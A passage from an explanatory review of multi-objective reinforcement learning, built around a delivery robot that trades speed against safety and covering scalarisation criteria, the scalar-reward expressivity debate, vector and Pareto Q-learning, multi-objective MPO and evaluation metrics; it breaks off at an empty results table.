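Variation also lowers B's ESR score. If half its shifts were worth (6, 2) and the other half (2, 6), it would still score 4 by SER but only 2 by ESR.

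With a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, half the coin-toss shifts score 6 and half score 4, for an average of 5. Applying the weights to the average outcome, (5, 5), also gives 5.

The example assumes that the robot keeps one policy for a whole shift, perhaps because its permit requires it. If it could switch policies between parcels, it could follow A for five deliveries and C for the other five, earn (5, 5) in every shift and beat B under both criteria. White showed in 1982 that policies that also depend on time can dominate policies that depend only on the current state. Past rewards can matter too, since a robot that has been punctual all morning has more reason to be careful in the afternoon.

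The right criterion depends on who experiences the results and how often. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so SER is suitable. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately and the commuter needs ESR. A patient who will undergo a treatment once also needs ESR, as does the delivery company if the city fines it after any shift with fewer than four careful trips. The coin toss averages five careful trips per shift, which satisfies a constraint on the average, but the company would pay the fine after half its shifts.

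Researchers disagree about which criterion fairness requires. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare, which is a form of ESR. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" and maximises the welfare of the expected returns, which is SER. That objection is too general. If the same two people live with the robot for a year, good and bad shifts even out, and the average is a reasonable measure of how it treats them. But in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon describe a delivery company that serves only one of its two large clients in each run, chosen at random. The clients receive equal service on average, but one that receives nothing in a run may end the contract before later runs can make up for it.

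*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds a third criterion, which applies the utility function to the reward at every step and adds up the results. Under the worst-objective rule, the robot would earn a point only for deliveries that were both punctual and careful. A and C would score 0. B would score between 0 and 4, depending on how many of its punctual deliveries were also careful. This criterion suits immediate harm, such as injuries in a car crash, where one hard impact is much worse than several light ones.

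Some problems involve all three timescales. Mertens and colleagues simulated a company that assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances every day for a month. A worker can suffer from a high dose in one day, a high total for the month or a high average over many months. The policy trained by ESR rotated the workers so that each one's monthly total stayed near the limit, though some daily doses were too high. The policy trained by SER protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third. When the researchers combined all three criteria, the policy gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task even more often. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need the company might not have noticed from the monthly totals alone. The demonstration was small, with three training runs per method, and each criterion had its own learning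 algorithm, which may explain some of the differences.

### Where the utility function comes from

Roijers and colleagues start from the premise that somebody always reduces the vector of returns to a single judgement before a policy goes into use, even if this happens only in that person's head. This is the utility-based approach. It contrasts with an older approach that assumes the Pareto front is the solution, whatever people's preferences are. Hayes and colleagues divide the utility-based approach into five steps:

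1. Collect everything known about the users' utility.
2. Decide which types of policy are acceptable, for example whether they may be random.
3. Work out which set of policies could contain the best one.
4. Choose an algorithm that finds this set.
5. If the set has several members, give the users a way to choose.

Sometimes people can state the function in advance. A transport authority might convert travel time into the cost of lost productivity, and pollution into the price of pollution credits, then add the two. If the price of credits changes daily, the authority knows the form of the function in advance but not the weights, and it can choose from a coverage set each day, as the mining company does.

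When people can't state a function, a system can ask them questions. Hayes and colleagues describe work by Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), who ask users to compare possible outcomes and then fit a Gaussian process to their answers. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function along with its uncertainty. The method also assumes that more of any objective is better, which provides information without further questions. In the robot's case, if the company answered two questions by preferring B to A and B to C, the designer would know that no weighted sum could represent its preferences.

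Other methods rely partly or wholly on behaviour. Deschamps and colleagues describe DWPI, which infers a user's weights from demonstrations, and MORAL, which learns several reward functions from experts and then asks the user how to combine them. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues (2023) that watches how a person reacts to its actions. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of their preferences and switches to another policy. All these methods assume that answers and behaviour reveal what people want, but Deschamps and colleagues warn that economists have found gaps between the preferences people show and the ones they hold.

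The function can also stay implicit. The designer shows people a set of policies and the return of each, and they pick one without explaining why. Roijers and colleagues recommend this for choices that are hard to quantify, such as whether a faster train line is worth a spoiled view, and for committees whose members have different priorities.

### Does this remove arbitrary weighting?

A set of finished policies shows people what behaviour they are choosing and also makes the choice easier. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives, and that decision analysts therefore routinely present the alternatives first. The delivery company may not know whether safety deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but it can probably say which of A, B and C it would rather deploy.

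But somebody still has to make the judgement. Moving a safety threshold from 4 to 5 changes the robot's policy as drastically as swapping two weights. If the threshold comes from outside, like the city's limit of four careful trips, the designer has a reason for it. Otherwise, it needs as much justification as a weight. The same is true of a tolerance, the units in the worst-objective rule and the choice between SER and ESR. Asking people for comparisons doesn't necessarily avoid weights either. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each comparison comes with a list of weights, because the preferred behaviour can depend on how important each objective is.

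The choice also becomes harder with more objectives. The number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and Deschamps and colleagues note that a front is difficult to visualise with more than three. One remedy is to keep a smaller set of policies, so that every discarded policy has a close match in the set, within some margin on every objective. But someone must choose the margin, and the discarded policies may include one that a user would have preferred.

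Who chooses the trade-off also matters. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a utility function written in advance for a whole population may reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. Letting people consult or vote on finished policies gives them a direct say, but it takes time and has the usual problems of voting systems.

Examining trained policies can also reveal that the objectives are wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller in which a single objective covers pollution across part of a city. After training, a map shows high pollution around a school, so the designers add a separate objective for schools and hospitals, which they could not have replicated by changing the weights on the original objectives.

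## Whether one scalar reward can do the same job

A designer who knows which trade-off she wants can avoid vector rewards if a single scalar reward ranks policies as she does. She can then train the robot with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers disagree about how often such a reward exists.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it arise from maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger needs perception to identify good nuts and memory to find the ones it has buried. Along the way, they make three claims about what a single reward can express:

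- A scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as a taste for risk or an aversion to it.
- For any behaviour, someone could in principle choose a reward that induces it.
- Maximising a scalar reward is the general problem and multi-objective learning is a special case, so a method that solves the general problem will solve multi-objective ones too.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies that although a scalar reward can represent a weighted sum, a weighted sum can't reach every good trade-off, and no single number can represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic order. It also reverses the claim about generality, arguing that methods built for vectors can handle a scalar reward as a vector with one entry, whereas methods built for scalars can't handle vectors.

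This is true of the format of the rewards, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Once somebody adds a utility function to rank the vectors of returns, there is again a single number to maximise, and a supporter of scalar rewards can ask why that number shouldn't be the reward. But the utility function applies to returns, which are totals, while a reward arrives one step at a time. The dispute therefore depends on whether the utility of a total can always be divided into rewards for single steps.

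Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain that work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This is evidence about how animals evolved, but it doesn't show that a single reward couldn't produce the same behaviour.

Their point about changing goals is more relevant to the robot. With weights of 0.5 each, the robot receives the same reward, 0.5, for a punctual but careless delivery as for a late but careful one. If the company later decides to care only about safety, the robot's past rewards therefore won't show which of its habits were safe.

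### No weights select B

Let w be the weight on speed, between 0 and 1, and let 1 − w be the weight on safety. The robot's three policies then score:

- A: 10w
- B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- C: 10(1 − w)

The scores of A and C add up to 10, so the higher of the two is always at least 5. B always scores 4, which is at least one point less. Measuring speed or safety in other units can't give B the highest score, because it has the same effect as changing w.

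On a graph of speed against safety, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5). This puts B in what Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region of the Pareto front, and they point out that no linear weighting gives the policies in such a region the highest score. If B were worth (6, 6), it would lie above the line and score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

The designer could also try a scalar reward that isn't a weighted sum, such as one point for each delivery that is both punctual and careful. This reward can favour B, but it expresses a different goal. Two policies could both be worth (4, 4), one with four deliveries that were both punctual and careful, the other with four that were only punctual and four that were only careful. The designer's rule ranks these policies equally, but the new reward gives the first 4 and the second 0.

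### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this problem is general. They consider any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on several objectives. They then ask when a scalar Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, ranks all the policies in the same order. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor have to stay the same. If such a reward exists, then a weighted sum of the per-objective rewards also produces that order:

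R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + w_k R_k(s, a)

It follows that if a rule's ranking differs from that of every weighted sum, no scalar Markovian reward can reproduce it.

The proof starts by describing each policy as a list of numbers, **m**(π), which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the reward for each state and action, multiplied by the matching number in the list and added up:

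J(π) = **R** · **m**(π)

This holds for the scalar reward and for every per-objective reward, so all these returns are linear functions of the same list.

The rule depends only on the returns on the objectives. If two policies have equal returns on all of them, the rule ranks them equally, and the scalar reward must do so too. For example, the designer couldn't add a bonus for left turns if it would rank one of two equally fast and equally safe policies above the other. Skalse and Abate then show that the lists policies can produce vary enough in every relevant direction for this condition to hold throughout the surrounding space. The rest follows from linear algebra, because a linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of those k functions.

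The theorem allows negative weights, but they don't give a sensible reward that favors B. Weights of −1 on both returns rank B first, with −8 against −10 for A and C, but they penalize the robot for being punctual and careful. They also rank B above the coin toss between A and C, although the coin toss dominates B.

Skalse and Abate compare their result with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group in which each member has a utility function and the group as a whole has one too. He assumed that if two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility, and he proved that the group's utility must then be a linear combination of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, the objectives replace the members, and the scalar reward replaces the group's utility. They needed a separate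 proof because there are infinitely many possible runs and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't hold in general under those conditions.

The theorem shows that, except in degenerate cases, no scalar Markovian reward can express lexicographic order, the worst-objective rule, constraints, or a threshold rule that counts how many minimums a policy meets. One degenerate case is a task where the safety return can never exceed the speed return. The worst-objective rule then amounts to maximising safety, so the safety reward alone expresses it.

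The theorem requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, not just the best one, and a sceptic could object that this is too strict. Weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on speed give C 7 points, B 4 and A 3, the same order as a safety-first lexicographic rule. The weights fail only when more policies are available. If the robot chose A for 61% of its shifts and C for the rest, it would average 6.1 on speed and 3.9 on safety. The safety-first rule ranks this mixture below B, but the weighted sum ranks it above B, with 4.56 points to B's 4. A larger weight on safety would fix this case, but a mixture with A's share closer to 60% would then cause the same error.

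Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment such as robotics, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same standard for the same reason. They compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". They conclude that none of the 17 can express everything the others can and is also straightforward to optimise. A designer who replaces scalar rewards with something more expressive may therefore be unable to train an agent to pursue the goal she states.

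### Writing a reward for a known policy

If it only matters which policy is optimal, Silver and colleagues are right that a suitable reward exists for a wide range of behaviour. Skalse and Abate give a method that works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The agent receives 0 when it does what the policy would do and −1 otherwise. With this reward for B, the robot loses a point whenever it departs from B, so B is optimal. This is consistent with the proof that no weights select B, because the reward depends only on whether the robot acts as B would and isn't a weighted sum of speed and safety.

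But to write this reward, the designer must already know what B would do in every state, which leaves the robot nothing useful to learn. The reward also ranks imperfect policies badly. The robot loses one point whether it brakes for a child where B would have driven on or drives on where B would have braked. In a new district, the designer would have to work out B's choices again.

Silver and colleagues don't base their argument on rewards of this kind. They call their own hypothesis much stronger, because it holds that intelligent abilities arise while an agent pursues simple, practical goals such as finding food. Even as a statement about possible rewards, the claim about "any behaviour" has exceptions if the reward must be Markovian. Skalse and Abate point out that no such reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If the mixture is optimal,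 then so is playing rock every time.

### Mixing policies at random

Weighted sums work much better when policies can randomize their actions and only average returns matter. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that every Pareto-optimal policy is then optimal for some set of positive weights. Mixing policies makes the set of attainable returns a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and B is then no longer on the front.

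The randomness can be milder than a coin toss between racing and creeping. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study long-run average costs in problems with finitely many states and actions. They prove that each corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy, and that policies at neighbouring corners differ in just one state. To reach a point on the edge between two corners, an agent needs to randomise only in that state. The robot, for example, might sometimes wait and sometimes drive on at one crossing. They also prove that for any strictly increasing utility function of the average returns, linear or not, an optimal policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives.

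This result also suggests that B's dent exists partly because there are only three policies to choose from. A and C behave differently almost everywhere, and a real robot would have many policies between them. If changing the action in one state usually changes the returns only a little, neighbouring corners lie close together and the dents between them are shallow. The dents can still be deep where a single decision matters a lot, such as the choice between two routes.

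Weighted sums can even find the best value under the worst-objective rule. Park and colleagues showed that this value equals the best weighted return under one particular set of weights, which they find by minimising a convex function. With weights of w and 1 − w, the robot's best weighted return is

L(w) = max(10w, 10(1 − w))

This is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 5, the same as the worst return of the coin toss between A and C. But at those weights A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so the reward doesn't favor the coin toss. An ordinary algorithm trained on it could settle on A, whose worst return is 0.

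Qiu and colleagues describe this as a lack of control, since no weight singles out a particular mixture. They recommend the Tchebycheff function, in a form that counts only the largest weighted shortfall. If the robot uses A for a fraction p of its shifts and C for the rest, its shortfalls are 10(1 − p) on speed and 10p on safety. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two are equal:

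10w(1 − p) = 10(1 − w)p

This gives p = w, so a weight of 0.75 on speed selects the mixture that uses A for 75% of shifts. Each weight now leads to a different compromise, but the designer is no longer using a simple weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues also provide algorithms only for randomised policies, and leave efficient algorithms for deterministic ones as an open question.

The randomisation argument therefore supports weighted sums only for people who accept random behaviour and judge it by its average. It doesn't apply if the city fines the delivery company after each careless shift.

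### Adding past rewards to the state

A scalar reward can handle the fine if the designer adds the robot's counts of punctual and careful trips to the state and rewards the robot whenever the utility of those counts rises. Under the worst-objective rule, the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the smaller count goes up. Three deliveries that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) bring the counts to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the robot receives 0, 1 and 1. Over a shift, these rewards add up to the smaller count, so the robot prefers B to the coin toss between A and C, as the ESR criterion requires.

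Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how far this method extends. Richard Sutton's hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms of rational preference. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility for every possible history, and a scalar reward can deliver that utility in parts over time, as the robot's reward does.

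A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, under this axiom an event can weaken a preference between two futures but can't create or reverse one. The worst-objective rule breaks the axiom because an earlier trip can create a preference. At the start of a shift, a trip that is only punctual and a trip that is only careful are each worth nothing on their own. After one trip that was only punctual, a careful trip is worth a point and another punctual one is worth nothing.

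Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities of a return across every conceivable run. This theorem doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' claim, because their framework lets the environment use the agent's whole history when it produces a reward.

Skalse and Abate mention one exception, an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, so the state already records the past. They object that a designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. This objection applies less to the robot's counters, which work in any city.

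The counters also multiply the number of states. After ten deliveries, each count can be anything from 0 to 10, so the robot may have to distinguish up to 121 versions of what used to be one state, or up to 14,641 with four objectives. Some goals depend on more than totals, and Bowling and colleagues warn that in general the reward requires a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent may be unable to keep. The designer also still needs separate measurements of speed and safety to update the counts, so she has moved the vector from the reward into the state.

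The method also works only for the utility of single runs. Suppose the company wants the highest average speed return with an average safety return of at least 4. It prefers B to A, because A is too dangerous. Suppose the robot then uses C for half its shifts in either case. B and C together average (2, 7), and A and C together average (5, 5). Both mixtures are safe enough, so the company now prefers the faster one, which includes A. Mixing each option with the same third policy has reversed the company's preference, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints on averages can violate both independence and continuity.

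Limits on averages are common and often sensible, for example when harm builds up slowly over a year, though someone who treats the axioms as the definition of rationality will conclude that the company's goal is confused. The designer can meet the axioms by treating the whole year as one run and putting the year's totals in the state. This makes a scalar reward possible again, but the robot has to keep counts over a much longer period and waits longer to learn whether it has met the limit.

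### What weightings miss in experiments

Weighted sums remain by far the most popular way to scalarise multi-objective problems, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), so it matters how much they miss in practice. Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested this on two small problems in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. One was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine searches a grid for treasure. The more valuable treasures lie farther away and each step loses a point, so the submarine must trade treasure against time. The version they used has a concave front and ten Pareto-optimal solutions.

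Each agent trained for 400,000 steps with one of 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. One set of agents used a weighted sum and another used the Tchebycheff function. The comparison was Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies at once without weights. Results were averaged over ten trials.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
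| Tchebycheff | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible returns the solutions dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the true front's hypervolume with only two solutions, so a designer who looked only at this measure would hardly notice that eight were missing.

The two solutions were the extremes, with discounted returns of (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for the farthest. Trying more finely spaced weights would not have found the solution worth (1.96, −4.10), for the same reason that no weights select B. This solution beats the nearest treasure only if the weight on treasure is above 0.76, and it beats the farthest only if that weight is below 0.22. The two extremes would be much more useful if the submarine could choose between them at random. A coin toss averages about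 (9.8, −4.8), which beats (1.96, −4.10) on treasure but not on time. Choosing the nearest treasure slightly more often beats it on both.

The shape of the front can't explain the Tchebycheff function's poor result, since every Pareto-optimal solution is best for some setting of its weights. The 11 settings may have missed some of those weights. The learning algorithm is another likely cause, because it applies the function to its estimates at every step and isn't guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy. Shah and Jeewa also saw both kinds of agents find solutions during training and then lose them.

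The order changed in the second problem, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes and nobody knows the true front. With 64 settings of the weights, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and the Tchebycheff function found 9, though the paper elsewhere gives 14 and 11. The weighted sum also had a higher hypervolume, 71.4 against 49. Shah and Jeewa suggest that a weighted sum can reach some of the solutions because they lie outside the concave parts of the front. Most of the 64 settings led to a solution that another setting had already found or to none at all, so much of the training was wasted. Pareto Q-learning might have avoided this waste, but Shah and Jeewa couldn't use it because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and Four-Room has too many combinations.

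## How multi-objective algorithms learn policies

The choice of algorithm depends on what the designer knows about people's preferences before training. If she knows the utility function and doesn't expect it to change, she can use a single-policy method, which looks for the policy that maximises it. Otherwise she needs a multi-policy method, which returns a set of policies for somebody to choose from later. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning a trip. A traveller with a fixed budget needs only the best trip within it, while one who hasn't decided how to weigh time against money needs to see every undominated trip.

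### Q-learning with vectors

Many single-policy methods extend Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

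The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Hayes and colleagues explain that the multi-objective version needs two changes. Each estimate becomes a vector, and the utility function picks the next action, because vectors have no maximum of their own:

**Q**(s, a) ← **Q**(s, a) + α[**r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*) − **Q**(s, a)]

Here a\* is the action that the utility function ranks highest in the new state. Suppose the current estimate is (2, 0), the reward is (1, −1), the estimate for a\* is (3, 1), the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The update then takes three steps:

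1. Add the reward to the next estimate: (1, −1) + (3, 1) = (4, 0).
2. Subtract the current estimate: (4, 0) − (2, 0) = (2, 0).
3. Move half of that distance: (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0).

The estimate for the first objective rises from 2 to 3. The estimate for the second stays at 0 because the immediate loss cancels the expected later gain.

Now suppose the new state also offers an action with an estimate of (2, 2). A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 scores the two actions 2.2 and 2, so a\* is still the first one. If the agent instead uses the worst-objective rule, the actions score 1 and 2. The second action is then a\*, and the update gives (2.5, 0.5). The utility function therefore affects what the agent learns as well as what it does.

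The agent must use one action for the whole vector. Taking the best estimate for each objective separately would give (3, 2), which neither action produces. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that this mistake makes the estimates too high.

With a weighted sum, vector Q-learning is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning on a single reward, and the usual convergence proofs still apply. With a non-linear utility function, the best action can depend on past rewards. If the rewards so far total (0, 3), the two actions lead to expected totals of (3, 4) and (2, 5), and the first is now better under the worst-objective rule. The algorithm therefore has to add the running total to the state, like the counters that let a scalar reward handle the city's fine. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States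 Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states a practical consequence in its title. The delivery robot would have to keep measuring its distance from pedestrians after it stopped learning, because its choices would depend on the running total.

Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly to raise its utility, so they can use any utility function. Expected Utility Policy Gradient, for example, simulates whole runs and applies the utility function to past and future rewards together, as ESR requires. These methods generally produce stochastic policies, a problem if the designer has ruled out random behaviour. But Ding and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Röpke and others in which such policies typically became close to deterministic during training.

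### Learning a set of policies

The simplest multi-policy method is to train repeatedly, using different weights each time. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes this as splitting one multi-objective problem into many single-objective ones. The runs can proceed in parallel, and those with similar weights can share what they learn, since their best policies are often similar.

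Training on a fixed grid of weights may produce the same policy repeatedly, as it did for Shah and Jeewa. An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next weights. For example, the robot's designer could train once with all the weight on speed and once with all of it on safety, which would give her A and C. These policies tie at 5 when the weights are equal, so she would train with equal weights next. If that run found nothing better than 5, she could stop after three runs. The best attainable score is a convex function of the weights, so no policy could then beat both A and C at any other weights. This assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weights, which training often fails to do.

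A designer can also train one neural network that takes the weights as an input along with the state. The algorithm draws new weights at random for each training episode, and the network learns a vector estimate **Q**(s, a, **w**) for each action under each set of weights. Users can change the weights after training, and the behaviour changes at once. Hayes and colleagues report that this design worked better than several separate networks when preferences changed in real time. Such a network can become biased towards the weights used most recently in training, so its developers kept a deliberately varied store of past experience to train on.

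According to *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025), researchers condition these networks on weights because covering every increasing utility function is harder. The network therefore learns only policies that are best for some weighted sum, which would exclude B.

Pareto Q-learning can find B because it stores sets of vectors and needs no weights. For each state and action, it keeps every undominated vector that it knows how to reach. Suppose the actions in the next state offer (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the reward for moving there is (1, −1). The algorithm discards (1, 1), which (2, 2) dominates, adds the reward to the other two and stores (4, 0) and (3, 1). People choose from the vectors stored for the starting state only after learning ends. However, the method needs a table of states and actions, and Hayes and colleagues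 cited only an initial attempt to combine it with deep learning. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) calls exact Pareto methods computationally intractable in high-dimensional problems, which include most robot tasks.

Learning a model of the environment would help with changing preferences too. Once an agent can predict the results of its actions, it can plan a policy for any utility function without more trial and error. Hayes and colleagues found surprisingly little research on this approach. They also describe Q-steering, in which the user picks a target for the average reward, such as (5, 5). The agent then switches between policies learned for different weights to get as close to the target as possible. The user can move the target after seeing what is attainable.

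### Limiting each objective's influence

Because weights depend on the units of the rewards, the designer of a vacuuming robot who combines square feet cleaned, kilowatt-hours of energy and newtons of motor effort can't tell from the weights alone which goal will dominate. Abdolmaleki and colleagues developed multi-objective MPO, short for maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, to avoid this problem. Their designer sets a limit on how far each objective may change the policy in each round of training. A round has three steps:

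1. For each objective k, estimate the return Q_k(s, a) of every action under the current policy π.
2. For each objective, work out a new set of action probabilities that favours the actions with high estimates: q_k(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k).
3. Train one new policy to match all of these probabilities as closely as it can, with a cap on the total change.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the temperature η_k controls how strongly the estimates shift the probabilities. The designer sets a limit ε_k on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between q_k and the current policy. The algorithm then computes the temperature that keeps q_k within this limit. An objective with a larger ε_k has more influence, and one with an ε_k of 0 has none.

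If the designer awards 100 points for each careful trip instead of one, the safety estimates become 100 times larger. The algorithm raises the safety temperature by the same factor, so Q_k/η_k and the resulting probabilities stay the same.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a choice between three actions: one good for the first objective, one good for the second and one a compromise. With equal preferences, both multi-objective MPO and a weighted sum chose the compromise. They then multiplied the first reward by 20. The weighted sum switched to the action for the first objective, even with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 that were meant to favour the second. Multi-objective MPO made the same choices as before.

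Scale also mattered in a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid had to run fast with little effort. With the original effort penalty, the set of policies from multi-objective MPO had a hypervolume of 5.9 million, and the set from the weighted sum had 5.0 million. With a penalty ten times larger, the hypervolumes were 69 million and 26 million. The two methods did equally well when a simulated hand had to touch, lift and turn a peg, three goals that complement each other. In a motion-tracking task with five objectives, the weighted sum had the higher hypervolume, although part of its advantage came from policies that neglected or overemphasised one objective.

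One of their comparisons is useful even to designers who keep using weights. In the humanoid task with the larger penalty, they trained two agents to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards. One learned a single estimate of the combined reward, and the other learned a separate estimate for each objective and then added them with weights. Separate estimates helped greatly in this task, raising hypervolume from 2.2 million to 26 million.

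The designer still has to tune the limits by trying several settings and looking at the policies they produce. An ε_k sets how far an objective may pull the policy in one round, but not how many punctual parcels a careful trip is worth. In Deep Sea Treasure, about 300 settings of the limits found all ten solutions on the front, while 101 settings of the weights found eight. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expected that better-chosen weights would have found all ten, so in their version of the game the limits' advantage didn't come from reaching concave regions.

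Training a separate policy for each setting also takes a lot of computation. In a follow-up paper, *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, the same team (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trained policies that take the designer's weights as an input, so that one training run covers many trade-offs. Their method, DiME, applies the weights in the third step, where they set how closely the new policy should match each objective's probabilities. These weights are easier to interpret than limits and still don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

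### Measuring a set of policies

According to Felten and colleagues, a good approximation of the Pareto front lies close to the true front and offers a wide range of compromises. Hypervolume reflects both qualities. With two objectives, it is the area between a reference point and the returns of the policies in the set. Measured from (0, 0), policy B covers a square of 4 × 4 = 16, while A and C cover no area, because each has a return of 0 on one objective. Measured from (−10, −10), A and C together cover 300, and adding B raises the total to 316. B therefore accounts for all of the hypervolume with the first reference point and about 5% with the second, and researchers may choose the reference point arbitrarily.

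Hayes and colleagues add that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything people value. An extreme policy that nobody wants can raise it a lot, and a useful policy close to existing ones may barely change it. They recommend measuring utility instead. Expected utility is the average, over the utility functions that people might have, of the utility of the best policy in the set:

EU(S) = E[max over π in S of u(**V**(π))]

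This average is over u. The table shows both measures for the robot, with and without B. For weighted sums, every weight between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely.

| Measure | A and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | 300 | 316 |
| Expected utility, weighted sums | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Utility, worst-objective rule | 0 | 4 |

B is useless to people whose preferences are weighted sums and essential to those who care about whichever objective does worst. Expected utility captures this difference, but the researcher must first judge which utility functions people might plausibly have and how likely each one is, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

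Researchers often report sparsity alongside hypervolume. Sparsity is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring returns on each objective, divided by the number of policies minus one, and lower is better. A and C alone have a sparsity of 200, and adding B lowers it to 52. But two nearly identical policies would score close to 0, so low sparsity is a good sign only if the hypervolume is also high.

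### Wrong answers in random environments

Ding and colleagues tested vector Q-learning on a small problem called Space Traders. An agent carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each leg, and a failure on either leg ends the trip.

| Route | Chance of success | Average time out | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
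| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

One reward is 1 for a completed trip and 0 otherwise, and the other is minus the time taken. The agent should find the fastest deterministic policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time, which is an SER criterion with a threshold. The best of the nine possible policies is to go out directly and come back indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

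Of 20 training runs, each 20,000 trips long, only one ended with the best policy. Thirteen ended with the policy of going out indirectly and coming back directly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units. Four ended with the indirect route both ways, and two ended with a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time.

The main cause is that the agent chooses each action from local information. When it reaches the other planet, its success total is 0 whichever route it took. From there, the direct route back has a 90% chance of success, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one. The agent therefore always plans to return directly. Given that plan, only the indirect route out keeps the overall success rate above 88%. To find the best policy, the agent would have to account for trips that failed on the way out.

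Random successes and failures also make the estimates noisy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, all 20 runs settled on the same wrong policy.

They tried three remedies, all with the falling learning rate. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy in the original problem and two variants. One variant adds a stop on the direct route out, and the other changes the travel times so that a different policy is best.

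| Remedy | Original | Extra stop | Changed times |
|---|---|---|---|
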